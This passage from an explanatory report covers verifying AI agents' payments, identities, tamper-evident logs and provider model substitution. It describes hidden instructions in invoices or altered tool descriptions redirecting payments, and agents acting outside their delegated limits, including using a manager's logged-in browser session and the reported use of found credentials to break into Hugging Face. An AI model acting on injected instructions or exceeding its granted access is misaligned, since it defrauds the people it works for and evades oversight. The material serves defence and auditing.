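Payment companies are developing similar systems for shopping. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and the first version uses signed statements called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate listing the exact goods and price, while one who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. A payment mandate then shows the card network and the buyer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent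 Protocol in October 2025. Forkast's *What is agent identity* describes it as a cryptographic framework for verifying agents that make payments.

A cart mandate is strong evidence of what the buyer approved. An intent mandate is weaker evidence because the agent decides what to buy. If an office manager signs an instruction to buy printer paper for less than 900 euros by Friday, and the agent orders paper that jams the printers, the mandate will show that the manager authorised the purchase, and the dispute will be about whether the agent chose badly.

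The same idea could apply to the misdirected payment, even though it was a bank transfer. If a manager at the company had signed a mandate for this invoice, stating the amount and the account ending in 4471, the bank could have refused an order to pay the account ending in 9026. This would have worked whether the error came from hidden instructions, the model or the harness, but not if the manager had copied the account number from an invoice that a fraudster had already changed.

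### Signed manifests for tools

The harness also needs to verify that the agent is using the right tool. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool comes with a description that the harness places in the context window. Whoever runs the tool can later change this description, for example to add an instruction to send payments through a different account. To make such changes detectable, the tool's publisher signs a manifest containing the tool's name, description and input format, and the harness does not load a version whose signature fails verification. The signature identifies the publisher but does not show that the publisher is honest.

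*Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifest" to mean a record of a single request to a tool. The paper's software separates information meant for the user from information meant for the model, adds a timestamp, and checks the request against a set of rules. If the request passes, a secure device signs it. Other software checks the signature before the tool runs, and logs the request.

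In tests with up to 50,000 requests and three models, the work grew almost in proportion to the number of requests. The system reportedly accepted nearly all valid requests and consistently rejected invalid ones, but its reported average verification success rate was 80%. These figures are compatible if about a fifth of the test requests were invalid. The threat model assumes that attackers cannot extract the signing keys, so the results don't show what would happen if a key were stolen.

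Jamshidi and colleagues also write that checking signed requests against rules stops attacks in which hidden instructions take over tool calls. This is true only if the attack breaks a rule. A request to pay 48,000 euros to the account ending in 9026 would receive a valid signature unless a rule compared the account with the supplier register.

### How far adoption has come

The basic standards are widely used for ordinary software, but their use for agents is at an early stage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, concludes that today's frameworks can handle simple agents, but that delegating authority to highly autonomous ones raises long-term questions. According to NIST, many technology companies are building registries and credentials for agents, but FIDO, an industry group that develops login standards, is still in the early phases of its work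 on agent credentials for consumers.

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 received over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST followed its August warnings with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November it was still planning the project to demonstrate how to identify and authorise agents in practice. The concept paper limits the project's first stage to agents inside organisations, where companies have more control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. A bank that receives orders from an unfamiliar vendor's agent would therefore have to wait for a later stage.

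Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August that there was no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). His office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

### What a valid credential leaves open

An agent's credential identifies a deployment but not the model weights that deployment uses. SPIRE checks only the harness on the vendor's machine, so the certificate could stay the same if the vendor switched to a cheaper model.

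A valid credential also does not show that anyone wanted the action. Reece excludes this problem from the draft because limits on an agent's authority cannot prevent it from misusing the authority it has. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on security guidance for agents, says attackers could use an agent with excessive permissions to approve payments or change contracts while the audit logs look normal.

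The agent may also be able to act without using its own credential. If it runs on a manager's laptop, it might find a browser already logged in to the bank and make the payment there. The payment would appear to come from the manager, and the limits in the delegation would have no effect. This is a realistic danger, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with credentials they had found on the public web. Before relying on delegations, the company needs to remove other passwords, keys and open sessions from the agent's reach, and the bank may need to refuse agents that log in as people.

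Credentials also create risks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal agents' IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

### The privacy objection

Flanagan's worry about linked records also applies to agents' identifiers, even if every service is honest. A shared identifier could let services combine what they know about someone who uses an agent to cope with a disability, look for affordable housing and work out whether they can retire. The services might also learn which decisions that person is willing to leave to an agent.

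Flanagan therefore asks what the identification is for. Settling liability, improving the service and blocking attacks require different information, and some of these purposes may not require an identity. A service can verify that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave that permission.

To make it harder for services to link an agent's visits, the vendor could give the agent a different identifier for each service, as Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest for audit records. The vendor could compute each identifier by hashing a secret together with the service's name. An airline might know the agent as a83f and a clinic as 19c2, and only the vendor could show that they were the same. The agent would also need a separate key for each service, because two services that saw the same public key could match their records immediately. Even then, the services could link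 the visits through an email address or a payment card, and the vendor would still see everything. South and colleagues suggest similarly separating work credentials from personal ones, which would also let a service refuse an attempt to use information from work documents in a personal form.

Another approach is to hide the identities within a delegation chain. In a mailing-list message, Karp (2026) proposes that everyone who delegates authority should refer to the recipient by an opaque identifier, which doesn't reveal who the recipient is. Each delegator can then hold the next party responsible without disclosing that party's identity to the rest of the chain. If a payment went wrong, the bank would ask the company, the company would ask the vendor, and the vendor would identify the sub-agent. This protects privacy in ordinary use, but it slows investigations, and the trail ends at the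 first party that refuses to answer or has gone out of business.

Chan and colleagues consider showing sensitive details, such as the user's name, only to the authorities, but acknowledge that anyone who obtains them can pass them on. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. A payment service might process fewer requests from agents without IDs, but they think it should still accept some. Even so, people may be unable to use agents without IDs if websites slow down or block them too often.

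## Making the log tamper-evident

Credentials and delegations help settle a dispute only if someone has kept a reliable record of their use. The vendor's log may show that the purchasing agent presented a valid credential at 9:40 and ordered a payment of 48,000 euros, but the vendor can open the file and change the account number. Engineers make such changes detectable in stages, each of which catches an attack that the earlier ones miss. The first stage adds hashes inside the file, and the last keeps a fingerprint where the vendor can't alter it.

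### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the log contains payments of 12,000, 48,000 and 5,000 euros. A toy hash function could multiply the stored hash by 5, add three times the amount in thousands, and take the remainder after dividing by 101. The first entry has no predecessor, so it stores 0.

| Entry | Amount (thousands) | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
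|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 × 0 + 3 × 12 = 36, remainder 36 |
| 2 | 48 | 36 | 5 × 36 + 3 × 48 = 324, remainder 21 |
| 3 | 5 | 21 | 5 × 21 + 3 × 5 = 120, remainder 19 |

The file contains only the first three columns, and anyone checking the log recomputes the last one. If an employee changes 48 to 84, the hash of entry 2 becomes 28, but entry 3 still stores 21, so the check fails. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks a link.

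The chain doesn't protect its last entry, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. The employee can change the final 5 to 50, or delete the entry, and every remaining link will still be correct. The employee can also change any earlier entry by repairing the links after it. After changing 48 to 84, the employee replaces the 21 in entry 3 with 28, and the file is consistent again. This changes the hash of entry 3 from 19 to 54, but only someone who had kept the 19 would notice.

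*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that authorises agents' tool calls. The software also numbers the log entries and stores each entry's own hash. Its checker reports the first break and whether a missing number, a wrong link or an altered entry caused it.

Formatting differences can cause false alarms. One program might write an entry's amount before its currency, and another might do the reverse. The two versions mean the same thing but have different hashes. A recorder therefore needs a canonical format, which allows only one way of writing each entry.

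Hash chains can also track changes to a model. *AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one to record each step of fine-tuning and of "unlearning", which removes the influence of particular training data. Recording added 3.4 milliseconds per step, a slowdown of 5.7%, and changed the model's accuracy by less than 0.2%. A provider could use such a record to show how it got from one version of its weights to the next. But the experiments were small and assumed that everyone followed the procedure, so they do not show that the method would expose a provider that rewrote the whole chain.

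### Erasing the key after each entry

An intruder can repair a plain hash chain because hashing requires no secret. Message authentication codes do require one, but an intruder who takes over the recorder will find the key there. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed forward security, in which the recorder keeps replacing its key and erasing the old one. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method of this kind, and their conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

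1. The recorder and a trusted machine, for example one at the company, share a secret starting key, *A*₀.
2. For entry *j*, the recorder encrypts the data and hashes the result together with the entry's type and the previous chain value, *Y*ⱼ₋₁. This gives the new chain value, *Y*ⱼ.
3. It uses the current key, *A*ⱼ, to compute an authentication tag for *Y*ⱼ.
4. It computes the next key by hashing the current one, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and overwrites *A*ⱼ.

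An intruder who breaks in after entry 60 finds key 61. The intruder can compute every later key but not key 60, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. Entries 1 to 60 are safe from undetected changes, but the intruder can write anything from entry 61 onwards. If the intruder deletes entries 50 to 60, they can't continue the log from entry 49, because the recorder no longer has key 50. The company can compute all the keys from *A*₀, so it will notice the gap when the recorder next reports.

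Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't stop an intruder from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also write that a recorder with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine should send each entry there immediately. Their method is for recorders that report less often, and users can choose how often based on how frequently they expect break-ins.

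In the payment dispute, forward security would protect the vendor's log from an outside intruder but not from the vendor. If the vendor secretly kept a copy of *A*₀, it could rewrite the entire log with valid tags. The company also knows *A*₀ and could do the same, so the tags, like any message authentication code, would not settle a dispute between them.

### Logging fast enough

A forward-secure recorder must tag each entry before an attacker can reach it. Many logging systems put entries in a queue first, and an attacker who quickly gains full control of the machine may be able to alter the queued entries about the break-in. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system designed to prevent this. Nitro works inside the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system. It records system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel,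 such as to open a file or contact another computer. It tags each entry immediately, and each processor core has its own key so that the cores don't have to wait for one another.

Nitro also addresses a weakness in KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted next to the log. An attacker could delete the newest entries and restore an older tag that matched the shortened log. Nitro keeps its current tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. If someone later damages the log, an auditor can use the saved tags to work out which part is still genuine.

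In seven stress tests, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2% of the log data, while QuickLog2, which has similar aims, lost between 31% and 98%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress, and 2 to 10 times better on ordinary tasks such as web browsing. Zhao and colleagues also added their cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection, but the combination lost up to 52% of the data. A busy machine can therefore produce a log that is missing most events even though every surviving entry has a valid tag.

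Nitro could be useful alongside a recorder of tool calls, because it logs the system calls made by any program the agent starts. Its entries averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger. But a list of system calls wouldn't show an investigator which invoice the agent was paying or who approved it. Nitro also relies on a secret shared with the auditor, so its tags have the same weakness in court as Schneier and Kelsey's.

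### Merkle trees and short proofs

To prove that a hash chain contains a particular payment, the vendor has to produce the chain from that entry to the latest one, which could be hundreds of thousands of entries. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For eight entries it looks like this:

```
                        root
                 /                \
            H1-4                    H5-8
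          /      \                /      \
       H1-2      H3-4          H5-6      H7-8
       /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
      H1  H2    H3  H4        H5  H6    H7  H8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the entries. Each value above that row is the hash of the two values below it combined, as the IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) explains for a similar log. Changing any entry changes the root at the top, so that one short value can serve as the fingerprint of the whole log.

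Suppose the company has the text of entry 3 and a trustworthy copy of the root. To show that the entry is in the log, the vendor sends H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The company hashes entry 3 to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H3-4, combines that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and combines that with H5-8. If the result matches the root, the log contains the entry. This is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals only a few hashes derived from the other entries.

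An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash. For a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events requires 3 kilobytes of proof.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the company saved the root at noon, when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. At six o'clock the log has eight entries, and the vendor sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The company combines H1-4 with H5-6 and checks the result against the noon root. Then it combines H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8, combines H1-4 with H5-8, and checks the result against the new root. If both match, the vendor has only added entries since noon. The company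 can make this check without having kept any of the entries.

If leaves and inner nodes were hashed in the same way, an inner node could pass for a log entry. Suppose the vendor presents the hashes H3 and H4, written one after the other, as an entry. Its hash is H3-4, so a proof consisting of H1-2 and H5-8 leads to the correct root, although nobody recorded such an entry. The same root would also fit a log of four such entries instead of the eight real ones. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* prevents this by putting a byte with the value 0 before each entry and a byte with the value 1 before each pair of hashes, so that an inner node can't pass for an entry.

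### Two versions of the same log

Chains and trees don't stop the vendor from keeping two logs. The vendor could show the company a log with a payment request for the account ending in 4471, and show the bank a log with a request for the account ending in 9026. Each log would have correct links and a correct root. Showing different versions of a log to different readers is called equivocation, and nobody can detect it by examining only one version.

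The simplest defence is for readers to compare roots. If the vendor signs each root with the number of entries, two different signed roots for the same number prove that the vendor cheated. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record one another's latest hashes in their own logs. If the vendor's recorder sent its latest hash to the bank every hour, the vendor could not later change an entry made before the last exchange without contradicting the bank's log.

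Companies that don't want to rely on one another can use a time-stamping authority, an outside service that receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs both without seeing the log itself. This stops the vendor from inventing a log weeks later and claiming that it is old. But a dishonest vendor could prepare two versions of the log on the day of the payment and get a valid timestamp for each, because the authority signs whatever hash it receives.

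A transparency log goes further by keeping the entries, or their hashes, in one Merkle tree that many parties can inspect. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that link websites to their public keys. According to *Right to History*, it now protects billions of certificates.

The operator of a transparency log could also show different versions of the log to different readers. To prevent this, independent witnesses can countersign the log's roots. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) calls such a service a cosigner. Before signing a new root, a witness checks a consistency proof from the last root it signed, so an honest witness will never sign two conflicting versions. If readers require signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, any two conflicting versions they accept must have at least 2*k* − *n* signers in common. With five witnesses and four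 required signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat by signing both versions.

### SCITT, a general standard for transparency logs

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out the standard. In the payment example, it could work as follows:

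1. The gateway signs a record of the payment order, or only a hash of the record if the contents are confidential.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its published rules for accepting statements.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof.
4. The bank checks the receipt with the service's public key. It doesn't need to contact the service.

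The standard's example receipt is for a log of eight entries, and its proof contains three hashes, as in the tree above. The standard requires that a log only grow and that everyone with access see the same sequence of entries. It also requires the service to keep enough information for auditors to repeat its original checks.

The standard does not stop an issuer from withholding statements or registering false ones. If someone steals a service's signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. A company could then lose the receipt for a genuine payment record made after the theft, so it is worth registering important records with two services, as the standard allows.

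The standard was written for software supply chains, but many people want to use it for agents. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a list of the working group's documents, dates the standard to June 2026. In late November, it also listed 39 related documents, about half of them on AI agents or models. Nearly all of these are drafts by individual authors, so a company that adopts one may find that few other products support it.

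### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain in a recorder for agents' actions, and measure the contribution of each. Each event in their log has eight fields:

| Field | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed: pay 48,000 euros to an account |
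| Policy evaluation | Which rules the harness checked, their version and their verdicts |
| Human approval | Who approved the payment, when, and what the approval request showed |
| Execution | The exact order that went to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's confirmation or error message |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the invoice and other sources, and whether this was a test or the live system |
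| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, and with what authority |

Recording intent separately from execution would be particularly useful in the payment dispute. If the intent field contained 4471 and the execution field 9026, the fault would lie in the harness. But the vendor's software writes both fields, so the company would still want the provider's copy of the output. The recorder omits the model's chain of thought by design, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

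The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, normally of 100, with a Merkle tree for each batch. It then hashes the tree's root, *M*, together with the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1})

A small program on a public blockchain stores each 32-byte *R*, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. The encrypted contents of the events stay off the blockchain. Each event has its own key, so the vendor can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. An auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

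Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 events, plus 38 events from real runs of a coding agent. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes. Ordinary logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. They mistakenly describe the total of 48 microseconds as added time. About one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background in regular use. Neither delay would matter to an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer.

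In the tampering tests, a log of 10,000 events was attacked at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often each version of the recorder detected the attack.

| Attack | Ordinary log, or eight fields only | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
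| Showing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, as in the three-entry example. Merkle trees caught these too, because the altered event no longer matched the hash stored when its batch was closed. But a forger who can also replace the stored hashes can produce a second, consistent log, which amounts to the attack in the last row. The 100% in the Merkle column therefore covers clumsy tampering but not a skilled insider who replaces the hashes. Only the blockchain version detected a second log, by comparing it with the published values. Any other trustworthy outside copy of those values would have worked too.

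The eight fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack through hidden instructions, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 events, only one of which was correct. A text search for a delegation returned 13 events, again with only one correct. Searching by field returned only correct events in both cases. Any well-structured log could provide this improvement, even without the cryptography.

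The cost estimate depends heavily on the choice of blockchain. Storing one value used about 91,800 units of gas, the measure of work for which Ethereum and related networks charge. Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed a price of 0.01 gwei per unit on a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum, and a price of 2,500 dollars for one ether. A gwei is a billionth of an ether. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the cost is:

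1,000 × 91,800 × 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × 2,500 ≈ 2.30 dollars

On Ethereum itself, the same job would cost 6,885 dollars, assuming a gas price of 30 gwei. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for tampering. If the agent produces one event per second, events stay unprotected for up to 100 seconds with batches of 100, and for up to 10 seconds with batches of 10. Using batches of 10 raises the layer-2 cost to about 23 dollars.

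Bindschaedler and colleagues list six limits:

- **Missing events.** The recorder can't log an action that bypasses it, and nobody can tell from the log alone that it left out an event within a batch. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a harness's own hash chain revealed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.
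- **False entries after a break-in.** As in Schneier and Kelsey's method, an intruder who controls the machine can write anything from then on.
- **Lost contents.** If nobody keeps a copy of the events, the published values prove only that some log existed.
- **Unrecorded influences.** The recorder captures neither the model's internal workings nor messages that agents exchange by other routes.
- **Blockchain outages.** Events remain unprotected until the network is available again.
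- **Deliberate delay.** An operator can postpone publication to gain time for rewriting, unless someone is watching for late values.

The Merkle trees in the published design also differ from the internet standard. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't mention separate prefixes for entries and inner nodes. When a batch doesn't fill the tree, their software repeats the last entry, so a batch containing A, B and C has the same root as one containing A, B, C and C. A checker that examines the sequence numbers could recognise the false repetition, because every event has its own number. A company building its own recorder would do better to follow the standard tree.

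### When a blockchain is worth it

The main argument for a blockchain is that, unlike time-stamping authorities and transparency logs, it doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on someone to trust. If the vendor publishes its values on a public network, a court or an insurer that wasn't party to the original contract can check them years later, even if the vendor has gone bankrupt.

This advantage is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a reader must know which blockchain program and which account belong to the recorder, because the vendor could otherwise publish a second log under another account. Someone must also store the events and agree to disclose them. Companies that must settle these matters in a contract could also name a transparency log in it.

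| Where to keep the fingerprint | What it prevents | Whom one must still trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Deletion and alteration during a fixed period | The storage company, and the operator not to keep a second log | Internal investigations |
| Time-stamping authority | Inventing an old log later | The authority's clock and key | Disputes about when a record existed |
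| Witnessed transparency log | Changes after publication, and different versions for different readers | Enough of the witnesses | Companies that can agree on a log |
| Public blockchain | The same | The network, and whoever identifies the right account | Parties with no agreed referee |

If the company only wants to find out what its own employees did, a hash chain in write-once storage is enough. Many cloud companies offer storage that prevents files from being deleted before a set date. But a vendor that rents this storage can rent a second space and keep a different log there. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, an append-only log inside the operator's own domain still requires the reader to trust the operator.

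The four companies in the payment dispute had contracts before the agent made its first payment and could have agreed on a transparency log then. A blockchain would have added little. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from unfamiliar companies deal with one another briefly and any of them may later need proof. Even then, the low fees on layer-2 networks depend on prices that can change, and many of these networks rely on a single company to order transactions. If that company fails or refuses a transaction, users can usually submit it directly to the main network at a higher price.

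Publishing more often usually improves security more than choosing a stronger place to publish. A vendor that posts a hash of its log to a blockchain once a week has up to seven days to rewrite the log, compared with up to ten minutes if it emails a hash to a bank every ten minutes.

### Who checks the logs

Tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks it, and Certificate Transparency is the longest practical test of whether people do. Browsers provide much of the enforcement. Certificate Transparency policies, such as Apple's and Chrome's, often require each certificate to come with two or more signed timestamps from logs, according to a later version of the IETF draft on Merkle tree certificates. A certificate authority that keeps a certificate out of the logs therefore risks having browsers reject it. But browsers generally leave reading the logs to others, such as website owners,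 security companies and volunteers.

These readers have found serious problems. In September 2015, Google discovered through the logs that Symantec, then a major certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. In 2021, an outside monitor noticed that the entries in a DigiCert log no longer matched the log's signed root because of one corrupted bit, and browsers stopped relying on that log for new certificates.

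Other problems have gone unnoticed for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public internet service run by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs that anyone could check, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 because its monitoring had failed to raise an alarm.

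Agents' logs will probably attract fewer readers than certificate logs. Certificates are public, and a website owner can recognise one they never requested. A log of payments would contain mostly hashes, so a volunteer could check that nobody had removed an entry but could not tell that 48,000 euros had gone to the wrong account. Only the company, or someone with access to its records, could notice that.

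The bank could take over the browser's role by refusing any order without a receipt from an agreed log. Birkholz and colleagues similarly advise readers not to accept statements for which they can't find a receipt. The bank's refusal would give the vendor a strong reason to register every order, but not to ensure that the orders are accurate. To pay people for checking, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest requiring operators to deposit money that anyone who proves fraud can claim. They haven't tested this, and it would reward people only for finding fraud that an outsider can prove.

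For the purchasing agent, it would be more reliable to have the company's accountants check the log, because they already compare payments with the bank statement every month. Their software could check each payment's inclusion proof at the same time, and check every night that the log's new root is consistent with the previous one. The accountants would need to investigate only the failures, and the company would have to send any alarms to someone outside the team that runs the agent.

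## Checking which model produced an output

Neither a name in the log nor the model's own answer about its identity proves which model generated the disputed payment request. To check whether the provider used the model named in the contract, the company can statistically compare the provider's outputs with those of a reference copy, or have someone who has the same weights repeat the computation. If the reference is a file of weights, the company first needs to know that the file is genuine.

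### Signing the weights

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, usually spread over dozens of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a tool for signing a model's files. The tool hashes every file and signs a manifest of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can check every file against the signed manifest.

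The signer can use an ordinary key or Sigstore, a free public service that means developers don't have to guard a secret key for years. A developer logs in through an existing account, such as a work email address, and receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The developer signs the manifest and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log. Someone who takes over the account can still sign as the developer, but the developer may notice the signature in the log.

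The signature shows who published a file, but not which file the provider loaded onto its servers or which of several loaded models answered a request. A provider that keeps its weights secret can still publish a signed hash of them. An auditor who later gets access to the weights can use the hash to check whether they are the ones the provider committed to.

### Comparing two sets of answers

If the contract names a model whose weights anyone can download, the company can run a reference copy, send the same prompts to the copy and to the provider, and compare the answers. Individual answers will differ even if the provider is honest, because the software draws tokens at random, so the company needs a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

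One such test counts how often answers match. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference copy answers A 70% of the time, and the provider's service answers A 40% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two answers from the service with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The distance between the distributions is

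D = 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18

If both followed the same distribution, *D* would be zero, but with a limited number of answers it will differ from zero by chance. To estimate by how much, the company can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups, compute *D*, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original *D*, the company rejects the claim that the models are the same. An honest provider then has at most a 5% chance of failing the test.

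*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended this idea to longer texts by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Five open-weight models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per passage. The test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of the models. A test on characters instead of tokens, which is what most services allow, detected every complete change of model except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

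In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance alone would probably have produced no failures. Compression or a fault in the sampling code can also cause a failure, so failing does not show that a provider swapped the model. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of Together AI's services passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider knew of the research before publication.

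### Covert substitution

A provider that expects audits can make them harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the main methods against a provider that compresses the model, mixes answers from two models, or recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

| Method | Result against a compressed model | Other ways to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
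| Classifier trained on writing style | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing | Not tested |
| Asking the model its name | The name stays the same | A system prompt with another name |
| Comparing distributions of answers | Power below 20% for smaller models | Using the substitute for only some requests |
| Benchmark scores | Nearly equal: 78.2% and 77.8% for Llama 3 70B on a general knowledge test | Sending known questions to the genuine model |
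| Exact comparison without random sampling | Unusable, because even genuine services never matched exactly | Not needed |
| Comparing token probabilities | The strongest signal of the six | Withholding the probabilities |

Cai and colleagues found power below 20%, while Gao and colleagues reported higher power for the same kind of test. The way each group set the threshold may partly explain the difference. Cai and colleagues used shuffling, while Gao and colleagues drew extra samples from the reference model for their main results and warned that shuffling can reduce power.

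Mixing makes the substitute hard to detect because *D* depends on the square of the difference between the distributions. In the two-answer example, if the provider uses the substitute for one request in five, it answers A 64% of the time instead of 70%. *D* falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, so the company would need roughly 25 times as many samples to detect the substitution. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, when a compressed model produced 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate.

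### Audits in 2026

Buyers have the most reason to be suspicious when they use resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. It examined three of them closely, testing eight models on each. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting method matched the answers to a model other than the advertised one. Two of the services sold access to GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

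However, a matching fingerprint does not guarantee the same service. Two resellers passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with distances close to the official service's, but all three resellers' versions scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% for the official one. The cause is unknown.

The same study set up three honest services and three dishonest ones to measure the error rates. The fingerprinting method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The test by Gao and colleagues made these errors 4.7% and 18.7% of the time. Even at the lower rates, a large share of flags will be false if cheating is rare. If 100 of 2,000 providers cheat, the fingerprinting method will flag 95 of them, along with 57 of the 1,900 honest providers, so more than a third of the flagged providers will be honest.

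Honest providers also change their settings. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that several recent tests compare a service with the claimed model in one reference configuration, so a new system prompt or sampling setting can look like a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish setting changes from substitution by measuring how improbable each answer is under the claimed model. Legitimate changes in settings make the whole batch of answers more or less probable, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. When other tests made the same allowance for legitimate settings, they had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

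The purchasing agent mostly outputs tool calls, so a text-based test has little text to analyze. *AgentProv* (2026) instead offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which it picks. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of models in the paper's experiments. According to *CertClaim*, though, a new system prompt may change these choices too. The cheapest tests to run use very short answers, like the multiple-choice test described earlier. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of their one-token answers to trivial questions.

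In the payment dispute, none of these tests can show which model answered a particular request that morning, because they only measure how a service usually behaves during the test. For a closed model, the only reference for comparison may be the provider's official service. The company can use that reference to expose a reseller, but when checking the provider itself, it can only test whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

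### Why the same input can give different outputs

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can check a single request by replaying it, which means running the recorded input again and comparing the result with the recorded output. If the provider drew tokens at random, the auditor also needs the seed, the starting number from which the software computed its random draws. Even with the same weights, input and seed, ordinary servers do not reliably produce identical outputs.

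The reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers in these calculations with only a few significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8. Adding it to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

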